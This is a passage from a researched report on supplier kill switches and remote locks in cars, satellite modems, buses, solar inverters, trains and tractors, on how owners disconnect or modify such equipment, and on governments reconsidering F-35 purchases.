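In most of the cases so far, a supplier used its own switch, sometimes because a government told it to. But anyone who can log in to a management channel can use it. In 2022, Cory Doctorow warned that a hacker or blackmailer could stop John Deere's tractors. By then, outsiders had already misused this kind of access at least twice, disabling about a hundred cars in Texas and tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. Buyers of buses, solar equipment and trains have also found remote access or hidden locks that their suppliers had not explained. Those discoveries are harder to interpret, because a manufacturer may use the same connection to repair a bus or to disable it.

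### A borrowed password in Texas

Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, fitted cars with GPS devices that could keep them from starting, which helped it repossess them, according to The Independent. Staff controlled the devices through a website. In March 2010 police arrested a 20-year-old man the dealership had fired. They said he had used a former colleague's password to disable the starters and set off the horns of more than 100 cars (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*).

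The dealership's manager, quoted by the privacy blog PogoWasRight, said that staff first dismissed the attack as "mechanical failure", but then up to a hundred customers complained at once. Some horns went off in the middle of the night, and the owners could silence them only by taking out the battery. Other owners were stuck at home or at work, paid for tow trucks and lost wages.

Recovery was simple because the devices still accepted commands. The dealership reset the passwords, and the police traced the log-ins to the suspect, according to Engadget's *Disgruntled auto salesman bricks cars with remote kill-switch*. If the police were right, the man used somebody else's account, so closing his own when he left would not have stopped him. The system also apparently let a single user disable a hundred cars without anyone else's approval.

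### The attack on KA-SAT

The KA-SAT satellite provides home broadband across Europe. Its owner, the American company Viasat, sold the service through distributors, and a subsidiary of the previous owner still ran the ground network. Many customers had probably never heard of the company that had management access to their modems.

Early on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a flood of malicious traffic from modems inside Ukraine made it hard for other customers of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network to stay online. Shortly after 04:15 UTC, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that an attacker had entered through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets people reach a private network from outside. The attacker then reached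 the part of the network that staff used to manage modems, and sent many modems at once legitimate management commands that overwrote data they needed to connect.

The attack on Viasat affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. BTW Media reports that Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia, and that Viasat has not published the logs or the full technical evidence.

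The attack also affected German wind power. The turbine maker Enercon lost the satellite link it used to monitor and control 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). The turbines kept generating electricity because they could regulate themselves in automatic mode, according to a company statement carried by evwind. But Enercon could no longer detect faults remotely. Nearly four weeks later, it had reconnected just over half of the turbines, and 618 wind farms were still cut off.

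Viasat's engineers took 36 hours to work out that something had overwritten the modems' memory, according to *Defending KA-SAT*, DEF CON's summary of a talk by the company. Further attacks on the network continued for weeks. Some modems recovered with an over-the-air update, but the others could not because, as with Samsung's recalled phones, the command had disabled the connection needed to receive one. A factory reset could repair them, but Viasat found it quicker to replace many of them, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors.

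### Ruter's buses

Norway's national security authority, NSM, was warning about connected vehicles before anyone in the country tested a Chinese bus. One of its examples was the story of the harvesters stolen from Melitopol, according to a letter to the transport ministry from Kollektivtrafikkforeningen (2025), the country's public transport association. The association names John Deere as the company that locked the harvesters, but that remains unproven.

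In the summer of 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county, tested whether two electric buses could spy on people and whether a supplier could interfere with them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter took them into a chamber inside a mountain, where it could isolate them from outside signals. Specialists from the telecoms company Telenor and the University of South-Eastern Norway helped, according to Bus-News.

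Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet. The VDL bus could not receive software remotely, but Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. This gave Yutong access to the battery and power supply control system over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. The testers also found security flaws in an update platform used by Yutong and other companies, which the platform's provider fixed.

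Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable. The test demonstrated Yutong's access to the buses, but Ruter did not report stopping one. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) overstated the result, saying the test had shown that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. The inference is reasonable, since a company that can change the software controlling a bus's battery can probably write a version that cuts the power. Norway had about 850 Yutong buses at the time, according to EVMagz.

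Yutong replied that nobody could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). That did not answer Ruter's concern, because a bus without power stops even if nobody can manipulate its steering. The Pentagon's denial about the F-35 was too narrow in the same way. Yutong also claimed more broadly, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, the driver's interface and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle.

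Yutong's account is hard to reconcile with Ruter's findings, unless Yutong was describing how it uses the connection and Ruter was describing what the connection allows. In that case both could be right, and operators would be relying on Yutong to keep using the connection only as it described.

### Deye's inverters

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. In November 2024 some American homeowners found that their inverters had stopped working and displayed a message telling them to contact their dealer. The hardware came from the Chinese manufacturer Deye. Installers in solarken's forum thread, *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, said that the American company Sol-Ark sells Deye's inverters under its own name and has exclusive rights to do so in the United States. One installer had heard that the disabled inverters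 were counterfeits, but another said they were genuine Deye inverters that somebody had imported without Sol-Ark's agreement.

Several explanations circulated:

- Deye switched the inverters off. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates this to 15 November and, as the title says, includes two more countries.
- A firmware update stopped them, which is what the first installer had heard. This could also have been deliberate.
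- Very little happened. Deye said its own investigation had found that only "a few inverters have displayed a pop-up message", according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*.
- An outsider did it. Nobody seems to have seriously proposed this, but it was technically conceivable, because Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* describes security flaws in the online platforms that Deye and another company, Solarman, used to manage solar equipment.

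The best clue to the cause is the wording on the screens, which referred to exclusivity agreements, according to EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor of Sol-Ark. An accidental fault would not produce such a message, and a hacker would have little reason to write one. Most likely, somebody at Deye, or acting for it, built in a way to keep its inverters out of Sol-Ark's market. It is less clear whether someone sent a command to stop them or the firmware stopped them automatically when it detected an American location. Deye's reply also left open how many homes lost power from their panels, because it said only "a few" and referred to a pop-up message, which does not necessarily mean that an inverter shut down.

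If that explanation is right, the lock disabled the inverters it was meant to disable but harmed the wrong people. Many owners apparently did not know they had bought an unauthorised import, and the dealers who sold the inverters had already been paid.

### Newag's trains

From 2021, some Impuls passenger trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag would not start after maintenance. According to Hackaday (2023), an employee desperate to get them running searched the internet for Polish hackers and found Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers. SPS, an independent workshop that serviced the trains, hired the group to examine the software.

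The researchers had unlocked the trains after two months. In December 2023 they told a conference in Poland that they were confident the failures were "a deliberate action by Newag", as quoted by Railway Supply. They said the software would lock a train under conditions that someone seemed to have chosen to make trains fail after a visit to an independent workshop. Some conditions depended on the train's location. Another would stop a train after a million kilometres, according to RAILTARGET, which adds that other railway companies then reported similar experiences. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the findings credible.

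As the researchers described them, these locks needed no message from Newag. The instruction was already on the train and took effect when the train reached a certain place or had travelled a certain distance. Even if a railway had cut every outside connection, the locks could still have stopped its trains from starting.

Newag denies the findings and accuses the researchers of interfering with the trains' software. By July 2024 it was suing SPS and Dragon Sector, and SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024, and Newag demanded almost 6 million zloty (about €1.4 million), according to *Newag admits* (Woźniak). In a second case, Newag wants a further $1.36 million for unlawful competition and infringement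 of its personal rights, which include its reputation. No judgment in either case has come to light.

Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* notes that Newag has argued both that Dragon Sector modified its software and that it did not. The second position may be a legal tactic. The EU's top court has ruled that someone who lawfully buys a program may decompile it, meaning turn it back into readable code, to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops it from working properly. If the researchers changed nothing, Newag can argue that they corrected nothing and that the ruling does not protect them. But this argument also hurts Newag, because if Dragon Sector did not modify the software, it cannot have put the locks there.

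### What a search can prove

Dragon Sector has better evidence of intent than Ruter. Ruter found an update connection, which has obvious legitimate uses. Dragon Sector found that trains locked because they had been to a competitor's workshop, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. Newag says its concern is public safety, but a lock meant for safety would presumably check whether the train was safe.

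Most searches find something more like Ruter's connection, and governments have had to decide how much such a connection matters. Britain investigated from November 2025 to January 2026 and agreed that someone could disable the buses remotely, but found no evidence of sabotage, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026). Denmark's civil security agency told the Copenhagen-area transport company Movia that it knew of no case in which anyone had remotely disabled an electric bus, Chinese or otherwise. In its letter, attached to Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), the agency still advised Movia to consider whether an attacker could stop part or all of the fleet by compromising a single component shared by many buses.

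In *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), the Norwegian transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) judged that Chinese actors were unlikely to attack Chinese vehicle brands directly. It also said that the weakness Ruter had found could exist in modern buses from any country. But it thought the risk would grow if relations deteriorated, and inspecting a bus cannot show how the intentions of its manufacturer's government will change.

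Failing to find an undisclosed channel is limited evidence that none exists, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was. In September 2026 Movia released a review by the consultancy EY that found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. Yutong scored 100 per cent for software updates, but a supplier with something to hide could probably have got the same score.

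A physical test is better but can still miss things. In *ITS Norway mener*, Hanne Nettum Breivik of the transport technology association ITS Norway and Arild Tjomsland, one of the specialists who worked on Ruter's test, discuss its limits (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026). They point out that outsiders can also affect a modern vehicle through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite signals, and that a manufacturer can hide an electronic SIM at microchip level. Ruter had said that its bus had only one external connection and would be easy to isolate. Tjomsland's later caution suggests that buyers should not rely on that without more testing.

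PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* relays a Reuters story that people had found undisclosed devices inside Chinese equipment. They did not name the manufacturers or say how many products were involved, so outsiders could not check the finding or rule it out for a particular inverter.

Tests can also miss a kill switch that triggers only under certain conditions. A tester who drove one of Newag's Impuls trains around a yard for a week would have found that it worked, unless the yard was one of the listed places or the train passed a million kilometres. Even a perfect inspection covers only the software installed that day, and the next update can add the function the inspectors were looking for.

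Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) has commissioned a study of how to protect buses technically, including whether they can run for long periods without a network connection, with results due by 1 February 2027, according to its *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026). The ministry thinks Norway needs to reduce its dependence on a few suppliers whatever the study finds, partly because flaws in vehicle software are so hard to detect.

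### Whether remote updates are worth the exposure

Remote updates let a manufacturer correct faults quickly without taking a vehicle off the road, which Breivik and Tjomsland consider a large advantage. Without them, a product keeps its security flaws until someone updates it in person. Viasat used over-the-air updates to bring some customers back online after the attack.

The value of remote updates depends on how easily a technician can get to the product. City buses return to a depot, so a garage can update them by hand with some extra labour and delay. England already does this with its 600 or so Yutong buses, according to a letter from the transport secretary summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Viasat could hardly send someone to tens of thousands of homes every time it found a bug. The case for remote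 updates is therefore much stronger for modems than for buses, even though modems have suffered the most damage from a remote attack.

Banning remote updates would not have prevented either attack. The Texas system was a lock for collecting debts, not a way to deliver updates, and Viasat found no evidence that the KA-SAT attacker had used its normal process for distributing software. The danger came from management commands that could disable many devices at once. A supplier can restrict those commands and still send updates.

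Requiring a second person to approve any command that disables a device would probably have stopped the attack in Texas, since one stolen password would no longer have been enough. It might not have protected KA-SAT, because an attacker already inside the management network can bypass an approval screen unless the modems themselves reject commands that lack two valid signatures. Limiting how many devices anyone can change in an hour would have helped in both cases by giving staff time to notice before most customers lost service.

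Logging helped the Texas police find a suspect, but only after a hundred people had been unable to drive. Logs would be more useful against undisclosed access if customers had their own copy, because otherwise they have to trust the supplier they are worried about. A record of incoming commands that homeowners could read might have shown whether Deye had sent anything to their inverters.

Local override lets the person with the machine keep it running whatever remote commands it receives. Enercon's turbines had something close to this, so 5,800 of them kept generating electricity after the company lost contact with them. Local override suits buses and power equipment, where the operator needs protection. It would defeat the purpose of an anti-theft lock or a repossession device, because the thief or debtor in the car could use it.

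Ruter is developing firewalls for its buses and plans to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they arrive, which would give it partial local control. The delay should be useful in a crisis, when the safest choice may be to install nothing. Inspecting updates will be harder than delaying them, because manufacturers encrypt them and treat them as intellectual property, according to Breivik and Tjomsland. Ruter may be able to delay an update but not read it, and would then have to decide whether to trust Yutong and install it.

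## How customers disconnect, modify or replace the software

Ruter can afford to build a firewall between its buses and their manufacturer. Farmers, readers and phone owners have used simpler methods to block a supplier's commands, some of which work well. Customers who use these methods usually lose whatever else came through the same connection.

### Four kinds of countermeasure

A vendor kill switch depends on five conditions, and customers have technical ways to attack four of them.

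| Countermeasure | Condition it defeats | Example | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the connection | The supplier can reach the product | Unplugging a tractor's modem | A lock already in the firmware |
| Disguise or move the unit | The supplier can pick out the right unit | Registering a Starlink terminal in someone else's name | A cut-off of every unit in the area |
| Replace the software | The product obeys | Installing modified tractor firmware | A shortage of parts |
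| Keep an independent copy | The user has no ready substitute | Saving an e-book to a computer | The end of a hosted service |

Disguise does little to protect a tractor from remote shutdown, because its modem identifies it to Deere's server wherever it goes. Disguise works better when the supplier can identify the customer only by the name on a form, as with the Starlink terminals in Ukraine.

A technician cannot remove a supplier's legal authority to act, so customers have to contest it in court. American farmers have been in litigation with Deere since 2022.

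### Disconnecting a tractor

An owner with physical access to a Deere machine can block later commands by unplugging its telematics gateway, which contains the modem. Deere cannot reverse this with an update because the machine no longer receives any. Deere could in principle build a tractor that would not run without regular contact, but a lot of farmland has no phone signal, so the tractor would also stop working for honest owners there.

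Unplugging a tractor's modem does not disable instructions already installed on the machine. A lock like those researchers found on Newag's trains would stop the tractor whether or not the modem was connected.

It is unclear how many farmers disconnect their machines, since they have no reason to tell anyone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which sets out a settlement between Deere and the US government, lists what they lose by doing so: wireless software updates, near-real-time information about a machine's condition, and its location on a map. Losing the location would matter most if the tractor were stolen.

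### The trade in modified firmware

Some farmers replaced the software on their tractors. In 2017 Motherboard's *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware* described a trade in Deere firmware whose restrictions had been removed by people in Eastern Europe. Buyers found it on invitation-only forums that charged for entry. To join one, the reporter paid another website $25 for a dummy diagnostic part and received a joining code instead. The forum had dozens of threads from farmers desperate to fix or modify their tractors. Forum members and farmers told Motherboard that much of the software came from Poland and Ukraine.

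The farmers were mostly worried about delay. Danny Kluthe, who raises hogs in Nebraska, told his state legislature that when a machine breaks down at a busy time, farmers often can't wait for someone from the dealership.

The forum threads show that a market for the firmware existed, but they are weak evidence of how many tractors it reached. Installing it presumably required physical access to the tractor. Deere does not seem to have blocked the firmware quickly, because in 2022 Cory Doctorow still described farmers using Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get around repair restrictions. A farmer who uses such software depends less on Deere but has to trust an anonymous seller, who could have added their own lock.

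### Sick Codes and the Deere display

An Australian security researcher known as Sick Codes has shown publicly how far someone can get into a Deere machine. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, he presented flaws in the interfaces that tractor companies' programs use to exchange data. The companies, including Deere, began fixing some of them, according to Farm Equipment. Fierce Sensors' *Sick Codes jailbreaks tractor at DefCon in right-to-repair move* reports that right-to-repair supporters then complained. According to TechRadar's *Even John Deere tractors aren't safe from jailbreaking and hacker attacks*, they complained because Deere had essentially responded by blocking people from customising or fixing their own equipment. Sick Codes decided to prove to farmers that they could still take control.

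At the DEF CON security conference in August 2022, the researcher known as Sick Codes showed that he could take control of the touchscreen displays used in John Deere cabs. He had worked on the 2630 and 4240, two of Deere's most widely used displays, and ran a farm-themed version of the video game *Doom* on stage. The Drive's *Hacker Gains Access to Tractor Diagnostics With New John Deere Hack* describes two stages. He first bypassed a display's check for certified dealers, which gave him access to the machine's logs. He then wired small processors into the circuitry and gained root access, which let him read or change anything on that computer.

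Few farmers could have copied his method because it required soldering parts to a circuit board, though he thought someone could turn it into a simpler tool. Deere told WIRED (2022) that he had needed "invasive/persistent physical access". That was true, but farmers already have such access to their own tractors. More importantly, none of these accounts describes him disabling an immobiliser or overriding a remote lock. Controlling the display is not the same as controlling the engine's computers, although it is probably a good place to start.

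It is uncertain whether Deere closed this gap. Sick Codes doubted that Deere could close it fully without encrypting the display's entire disk, which would require a major redesign and would probably not reach tractors already in use. If he was right, anyone with the skill to take apart an older display can still exploit it.

*New hack for John Deere tractors is latest tool in right-to-repair movement* (2022) warns that the security gaps farmers use to modify their machines also expose the machines to malicious attackers. This is a serious worry for any flaw that someone can exploit over the internet. It is less serious for the 2022 method, which requires soldering and hours of physical access, because an attacker with that much access could steal the tractor instead.

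### E-books and phones

Customers can protect an e-book more easily than a tractor, because a copy kept elsewhere is as good as the original. A customer who had saved *1984* to a computer in 2009 would still have had it after Amazon deleted it from the Kindle. A saved file would also have preserved the old text of Roald Dahl's books when the revised editions arrived. But the customer has to make the copy before the supplier acts, and Amazon made that harder in 2025 by ending downloads to computers.

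Phone owners can replace the operating system. Google sent its removal messages over a connection that its software maintained, so a phone running a version of Android without that software would not receive them. But the owner loses Google's app store, and some banking apps will not run on modified phones.

Any owner of a recalled Galaxy Note 7 who had blocked Samsung's updates would presumably have avoided the one that stopped the phone from charging, and would have kept using a phone that might catch fire.

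### What modified firmware costs the owner

A farmer who installs modified firmware loses the manufacturer's warranty, according to *American farmers install Ukrainian firmware on their tractors* (2017), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. That hardly matters on a 15-year-old tractor, but it could be very expensive on a new combine. An official update might also remove the modification, so the owner may stop installing updates and go without their fixes.

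Unofficial software probably lowers resale value too, because a buyer cannot easily tell what it does. An owner who restores the original firmware before the sale may avoid that loss, and the buyer might never find out that the software had been changed.

The legal risk is harder to estimate. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal in the United States to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. A tractor's firmware is such a work, even though the farmer owns the tractor. The act also bans supplying tools to break these locks.

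The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks, which expire after three years unless renewed. One granted in 2015, and renewed since, covers the software that controls vehicles, including farm vehicles. It lets owners break the lock when necessary to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify the vehicle. Security Ledger's *Hobbled by DMCA, Farmers are jail breaking Tractors* (2017) adds that the modified machine must still meet emissions requirements. Phones have a separate exemption, but there is none for removing an e-book's copy protection just to keep a backup.

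The US exemption lets farmers break the lock on their own tractors, but it does not legalise the sale of cracked software. INCIBE therefore went too far in describing the use of modified tractor firmware as completely legal in the United States. Security Ledger said it was unresolved whether a farmer could lawfully download cracked software. Few farmers can write firmware themselves, so the right to break the lock is of limited use without a lawful source of tools.

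### The case against Deere

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere over the shortage of lawful tools. It filed the suit in January 2025 with Illinois and Minnesota, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the next month, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*.

The case centred on Service ADVISOR, the program that dealers use to diagnose and reprogram machines. The government alleged that Deere gave the full version only to its dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics could get a weaker version that could not reprogram a machine's controllers, so they had to pay a dealer for many repairs. Deere called the lawsuit baseless and said it could not monopolise repairs it did not carry out itself, according to *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026).

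Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument in June 2025. According to *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, he reasoned that Deere controlled who could enter the repair market by deciding who could use the tool. He was ruling only on whether the government's allegations, if true, would support a case.

Deere settled on 8 July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. For ten years, it must offer owners and independent mechanics repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have, on "fair and reasonable terms". The order requires these tools to let them:

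- reprogram and reinstall the machine's software
- disable and reset an electronic lock or immobiliser so that they can diagnose, maintain or repair the machine
- return a machine to full operation after an emissions fault has restricted it
- do diagnostics and reprogramming offline, by 31 December 2026

Offline repair should help owners who have disconnected their tractors, because they may be able to use the official tool without reconnecting the machine.

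The order gives owners access to Deere's software but no right to replace it with someone else's. A parallel settlement with farmers limits changes to core software and factory performance settings, according to RFD-TV's *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window*. The order also doesn't clearly cover a lock that Deere imposed on purpose. If Deere locked a tractor over an unpaid bill, the owner could argue that resetting the lock was necessary for the machine to "operate in fully functional condition", which is the order's test. Deere would presumably answer that an unpaid bill is not a fault and that resetting the lock is not a repair.

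When it announced the deal, the FTC said the order would gain the force of law once Johnston signed it. The FTC still listed the case as pending after the settlement, but Deere agreed to follow the terms while waiting for his decision.

Deere & Company (2026) announced in April that it will pay $99 million to settle the farmers' own class action, with no finding of wrongdoing. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that both sides have agreed to interpret the settlement's repair terms the same way as the FTC's. Judge Johnston has provisionally approved the settlement and will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027.

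People disagree about whether the John Deere right-to-repair settlement pays farmers enough. Farmers will recover an estimated 26 to 53 per cent of what they were overcharged, according to a court document cited by The Drive (quoted in Tsai, *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, 2026). Lawyers for Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who was a named plaintiff and objects to the deal, put the figure between 4.1 and 13.9 per cent, partly because they deduct legal costs (Musharbash, Larsen and Showalter, *Objection to Final Approval of Proposed Settlement*, 2026). Lawyers' fees could take up to $45 million, and more than 200,000 people may share what remains (Farm Action, *John Deere Settlement*, 2026).

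Wilson's lawyers also doubted that the repair terms would change much in practice. The kit that connects a machine to Deere's repair software cost $1,100 and was out of stock in June 2026. Dealers appeared to keep exclusive use of Engineering Mode, a powerful tool for repairing a tractor's electronics with help from Deere's engineers. The lawyers wrote before the FTC deal, which is broader in some respects but does not name Engineering Mode in its list of required tools.

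### Whether repair locks weaken safety locks

A supplier can use similar locks to keep out thieves and rival mechanics. If the locks against mechanics push honest customers into buying tools to break those locks, thieves could later use the same tools. Doctorow predicted this would happen with the harvesters stolen from Melitopol.

There is good evidence that commercial locks create demand for tools to bypass them. Farmers bought cracked firmware because they could not get repairs quickly, and the security researcher Sick Codes attacked John Deere's displays after farmers complained about the company's fixes. In Poland, an independent workshop hired hackers to unlock the Newag trains it had been servicing.

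The claim that these tools are later used to defeat safety locks is still conjecture. No documented case is known of a thief using repair firmware to start a locked tractor, and CNN did not report how the attempt in Chechnya ended. Thieves also have their own reasons to break locks, and would try to unlock stolen iPhones even if Apple let anyone repair its phones.

The overlap between repair and tampering is clearest with emissions controls. A software change that gets a broken-down tractor through the harvest could also let it run for years with faulty pollution equipment. Both the copyright exemption and the FTC order guard against this. The order allows an emissions override only in connection with a repair.

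The settlements may reduce the demand for cracked software by giving owners a lawful alternative. WIRED, quoted by Tsai, reported in 2026 that Deere's official repair service had only about a thousand daily users a year after launch, and that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of it. Many more farmers may have access to the service, since they need a repair tool only when something breaks.

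The official tool can disable an immobiliser, which would help a thief. The order therefore provides for secure log-ins and a check that the user has authority over the particular machine. This should stop a thief without an account, but owners can also use the tool only while Deere's system recognises them. A farmer worried that Deere itself might lock them out still has a reason to keep a cracked copy.

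## How buyers bargain for control or change supplier

A farmer can keep a cracked copy of Deere's software, but a government that buys fighter jets or hosted email has to bargain with the supplier for more control or buy from another supplier. In 2025 several governments talked about giving up the F-35. By late 2026 none of the six countries compared here had withdrawn from a signed order, and Denmark had bought more of the jets.

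### What F-35 buyers said and did

| Country | In 2025 | In late 2026 | Best-documented reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Ordered a review of its 88 jets | Two received, 16 committed, review unfinished | Trade war and annexation threats |
| Portugal | Defence minister questioned the purchase | No tender and no decision | Doubts about the US as an ally |
| Spain | Ruled the jet out | No F-35s on order | European industry |
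| Switzerland | Stayed committed but disputed the price | About 30 jets instead of 36 | Price |
| Germany | Kept its order for 35 | First jet handed over | NATO nuclear role |
| Denmark | Ordered 16 more | Order final, for a total of 43 | Military build-up, Greenland |

Distrust of Washington mattered most in Canada. In March 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, asked his defence minister to look for alternatives to the F-35 "given the changing environment" (Dazio and Copp, 2025, *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim*). President Trump had started a trade war with Canada and was threatening to make it the 51st state, so Canadians had reason to distrust the supplier whether or not they believed in a kill switch. Trump also mused that year about selling allies jets with limited capabilities (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S*).

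Carney's review was due to end in autumn 2025. On 29 October 2026 the defence minister, David McGuinty, said it was still under way, according to The Canadian Press. The air force had received its first two jets days earlier. Buckby (2026) notes in *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* that Canada agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 jets but is committed to only 16.

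Canada's main alternative is to buy both F-35s and Gripens, which are made by the Swedish company Saab. Such a fleet could total more than 88 aircraft, according to industry sources cited in *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens* (Charron, 2026). Saab has offered to build the Gripen in Canada with several local aerospace firms, according to *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* (Pugliese, 2026). A Canadian government could therefore choose the Gripen for the jobs alone. The Gripen would not make Canada completely independent of the United States, because the American company General Electric makes the current model's engine.

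Portugal's purchase of the F-35 was practically final when the defence minister, Nuno Melo, questioned it in 2025, according to DW. He doubted America's commitment to NATO under Trump. He later said he wanted American and European manufacturers to compete for the contract, and Reuters' *Portugal wants US, European fighter jet makers to compete for future deal* described him as more open to an American jet than before. His call for competition could also have been a way to seek a better price. ECO News' *Portuguese Air Force favors Lockheed Martin F-35* describes a confidential study in which Portugal's air force has since ranked the F-35A first and the Gripen second on 20 technical criteria. The contract could be worth €3 billion to €5 billion, but Portugal has not opened a tender or placed an order.

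Spain had no order to cancel either when it ruled out the F-35 in August 2025. The defence ministry said it would rely on the Eurofighter and then FCAS, a fighter project with France and Germany. Breaking Defense's *Spain rules out F-35 order, prioritizes Eurofighter and FCAS* cites a report in El País that the government wanted to put European industry first. Spain had been moving away from the F-35 before Trump returned to office. In November 2023 the ministry told Janes (2023) that it knew of no Spanish interest in any jet except the Eurofighter.

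The choice leaves the Spanish navy without a replacement for its Harrier jets, which retire around 2030. Only the F-35 could replace them on the ship that carries them, so without it the ship would have only helicopters. For the longer term, Spain was counting on a joint fighter project, but that collapsed in June 2026. Airbus, Indra and other companies offered to develop a substitute, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Indra, others offer Spain alternative to FCAS fighter jet project*.

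Switzerland is the only one of the six to have cut a signed order, and it did so because of cost. The government believed it had a fixed price of about 6 billion francs for 36 jets. The US government disagreed, and in August 2025 the Swiss Federal Council conceded in *Federal Council determines next steps regarding procurement of fighter aircraft* (2025) that Switzerland would pay whatever price the US negotiated with Lockheed for each batch. The Council listed inflation, commodity prices and Trump's tariffs among the factors that could raise the cost. Some Swiss politicians also wanted to cancel the jets in retaliation for the 39 per cent tariff Trump had just put on Swiss goods.

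Keeping all 36 F-35s would have cost Switzerland another 1.1 billion francs. The government decided to ask parliament for 394 million and settle for about 30 jets, according to Breaking Defense's *Swiss cutting F-35 order by six* (2026). For security reasons, it chose not to leave the contract. Larson (2026), in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*, reports that the first jets are due in 2028 and that a parliamentary committee found the fixed price had never existed. The government also expects Swiss companies and their research partners to receive work worth about 73 per cent of the contract's value, more than the 60 per cent the agreement required.

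#### The countries that kept buying

Denmark had particular reason to worry, because Trump wanted to take Greenland from it. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, wrote that he regretted helping to choose the F-35. He warned that the Americans could disable the jets "by simply stopping the supply of spare parts", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Chair of Danish Parliament Defense Committee Warns NATO Countries*. The same month the defence minister, Troels Lund Poulsen, said Denmark should buy more F-35s, according to Bloomberg's *Denmark Is Open to Buying More F-35 Jets, Minister Tells Borsen* (2025).

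The government did what Poulsen wanted in October 2025, announcing 16 more jets for 29 billion kroner alongside 27.4 billion for Arctic defence. Reuters' *Denmark to Boost Arctic Defense by $4.26 billion, Buy 16 New F-35s* (2025) describes the package as an attempt to fend off American criticism of Greenland's defences. The order was final by 21 April 2026, according to a Pentagon report cited in MiGFlug's *Denmark Quietly Finalises Its Jump to 43 F-35s* (2026). Denmark may have judged that buying from the United States would make a quarrel less likely, even though the kill-switch rumour was expected to deter customers.

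Germany chose the F-35 in 2022 because it has promised NATO that its jets can carry American nuclear bombs. No other Western fighter is certified for the newest version of the bomb, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Germany seeks more F-35 jets as European fighter project falters* (2026). Changing aircraft would not free that mission from American control, because the United States also owns the bombs.

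The German broadcaster ZDF examined the confidential purchase contracts and concluded in ZDFheute's *US-Rüstungsdeals* that they put Germany further at the mercy of the Trump administration. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, rejected the fear of dependence, according to dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026), and accepted the first of Germany's 35 F-35s in Texas on 18 September 2026. After the FCAS fighter project collapsed, he named additional F-35s as one of three options, Janes (2026) reports, although his ministry had denied in February that it had concrete plans to buy more.

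Other European governments also kept ordering. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35As, and Belgium announced plans for 11 more the next month. Together with Denmark's 16, these come to 39 jets, compared with the six that Switzerland gave up over price. In *Paris Air Show 2025*, Jennings (2025) counted 13 European customers and expected about 700 F-35s in Europe by the early 2030s, including American ones based there.

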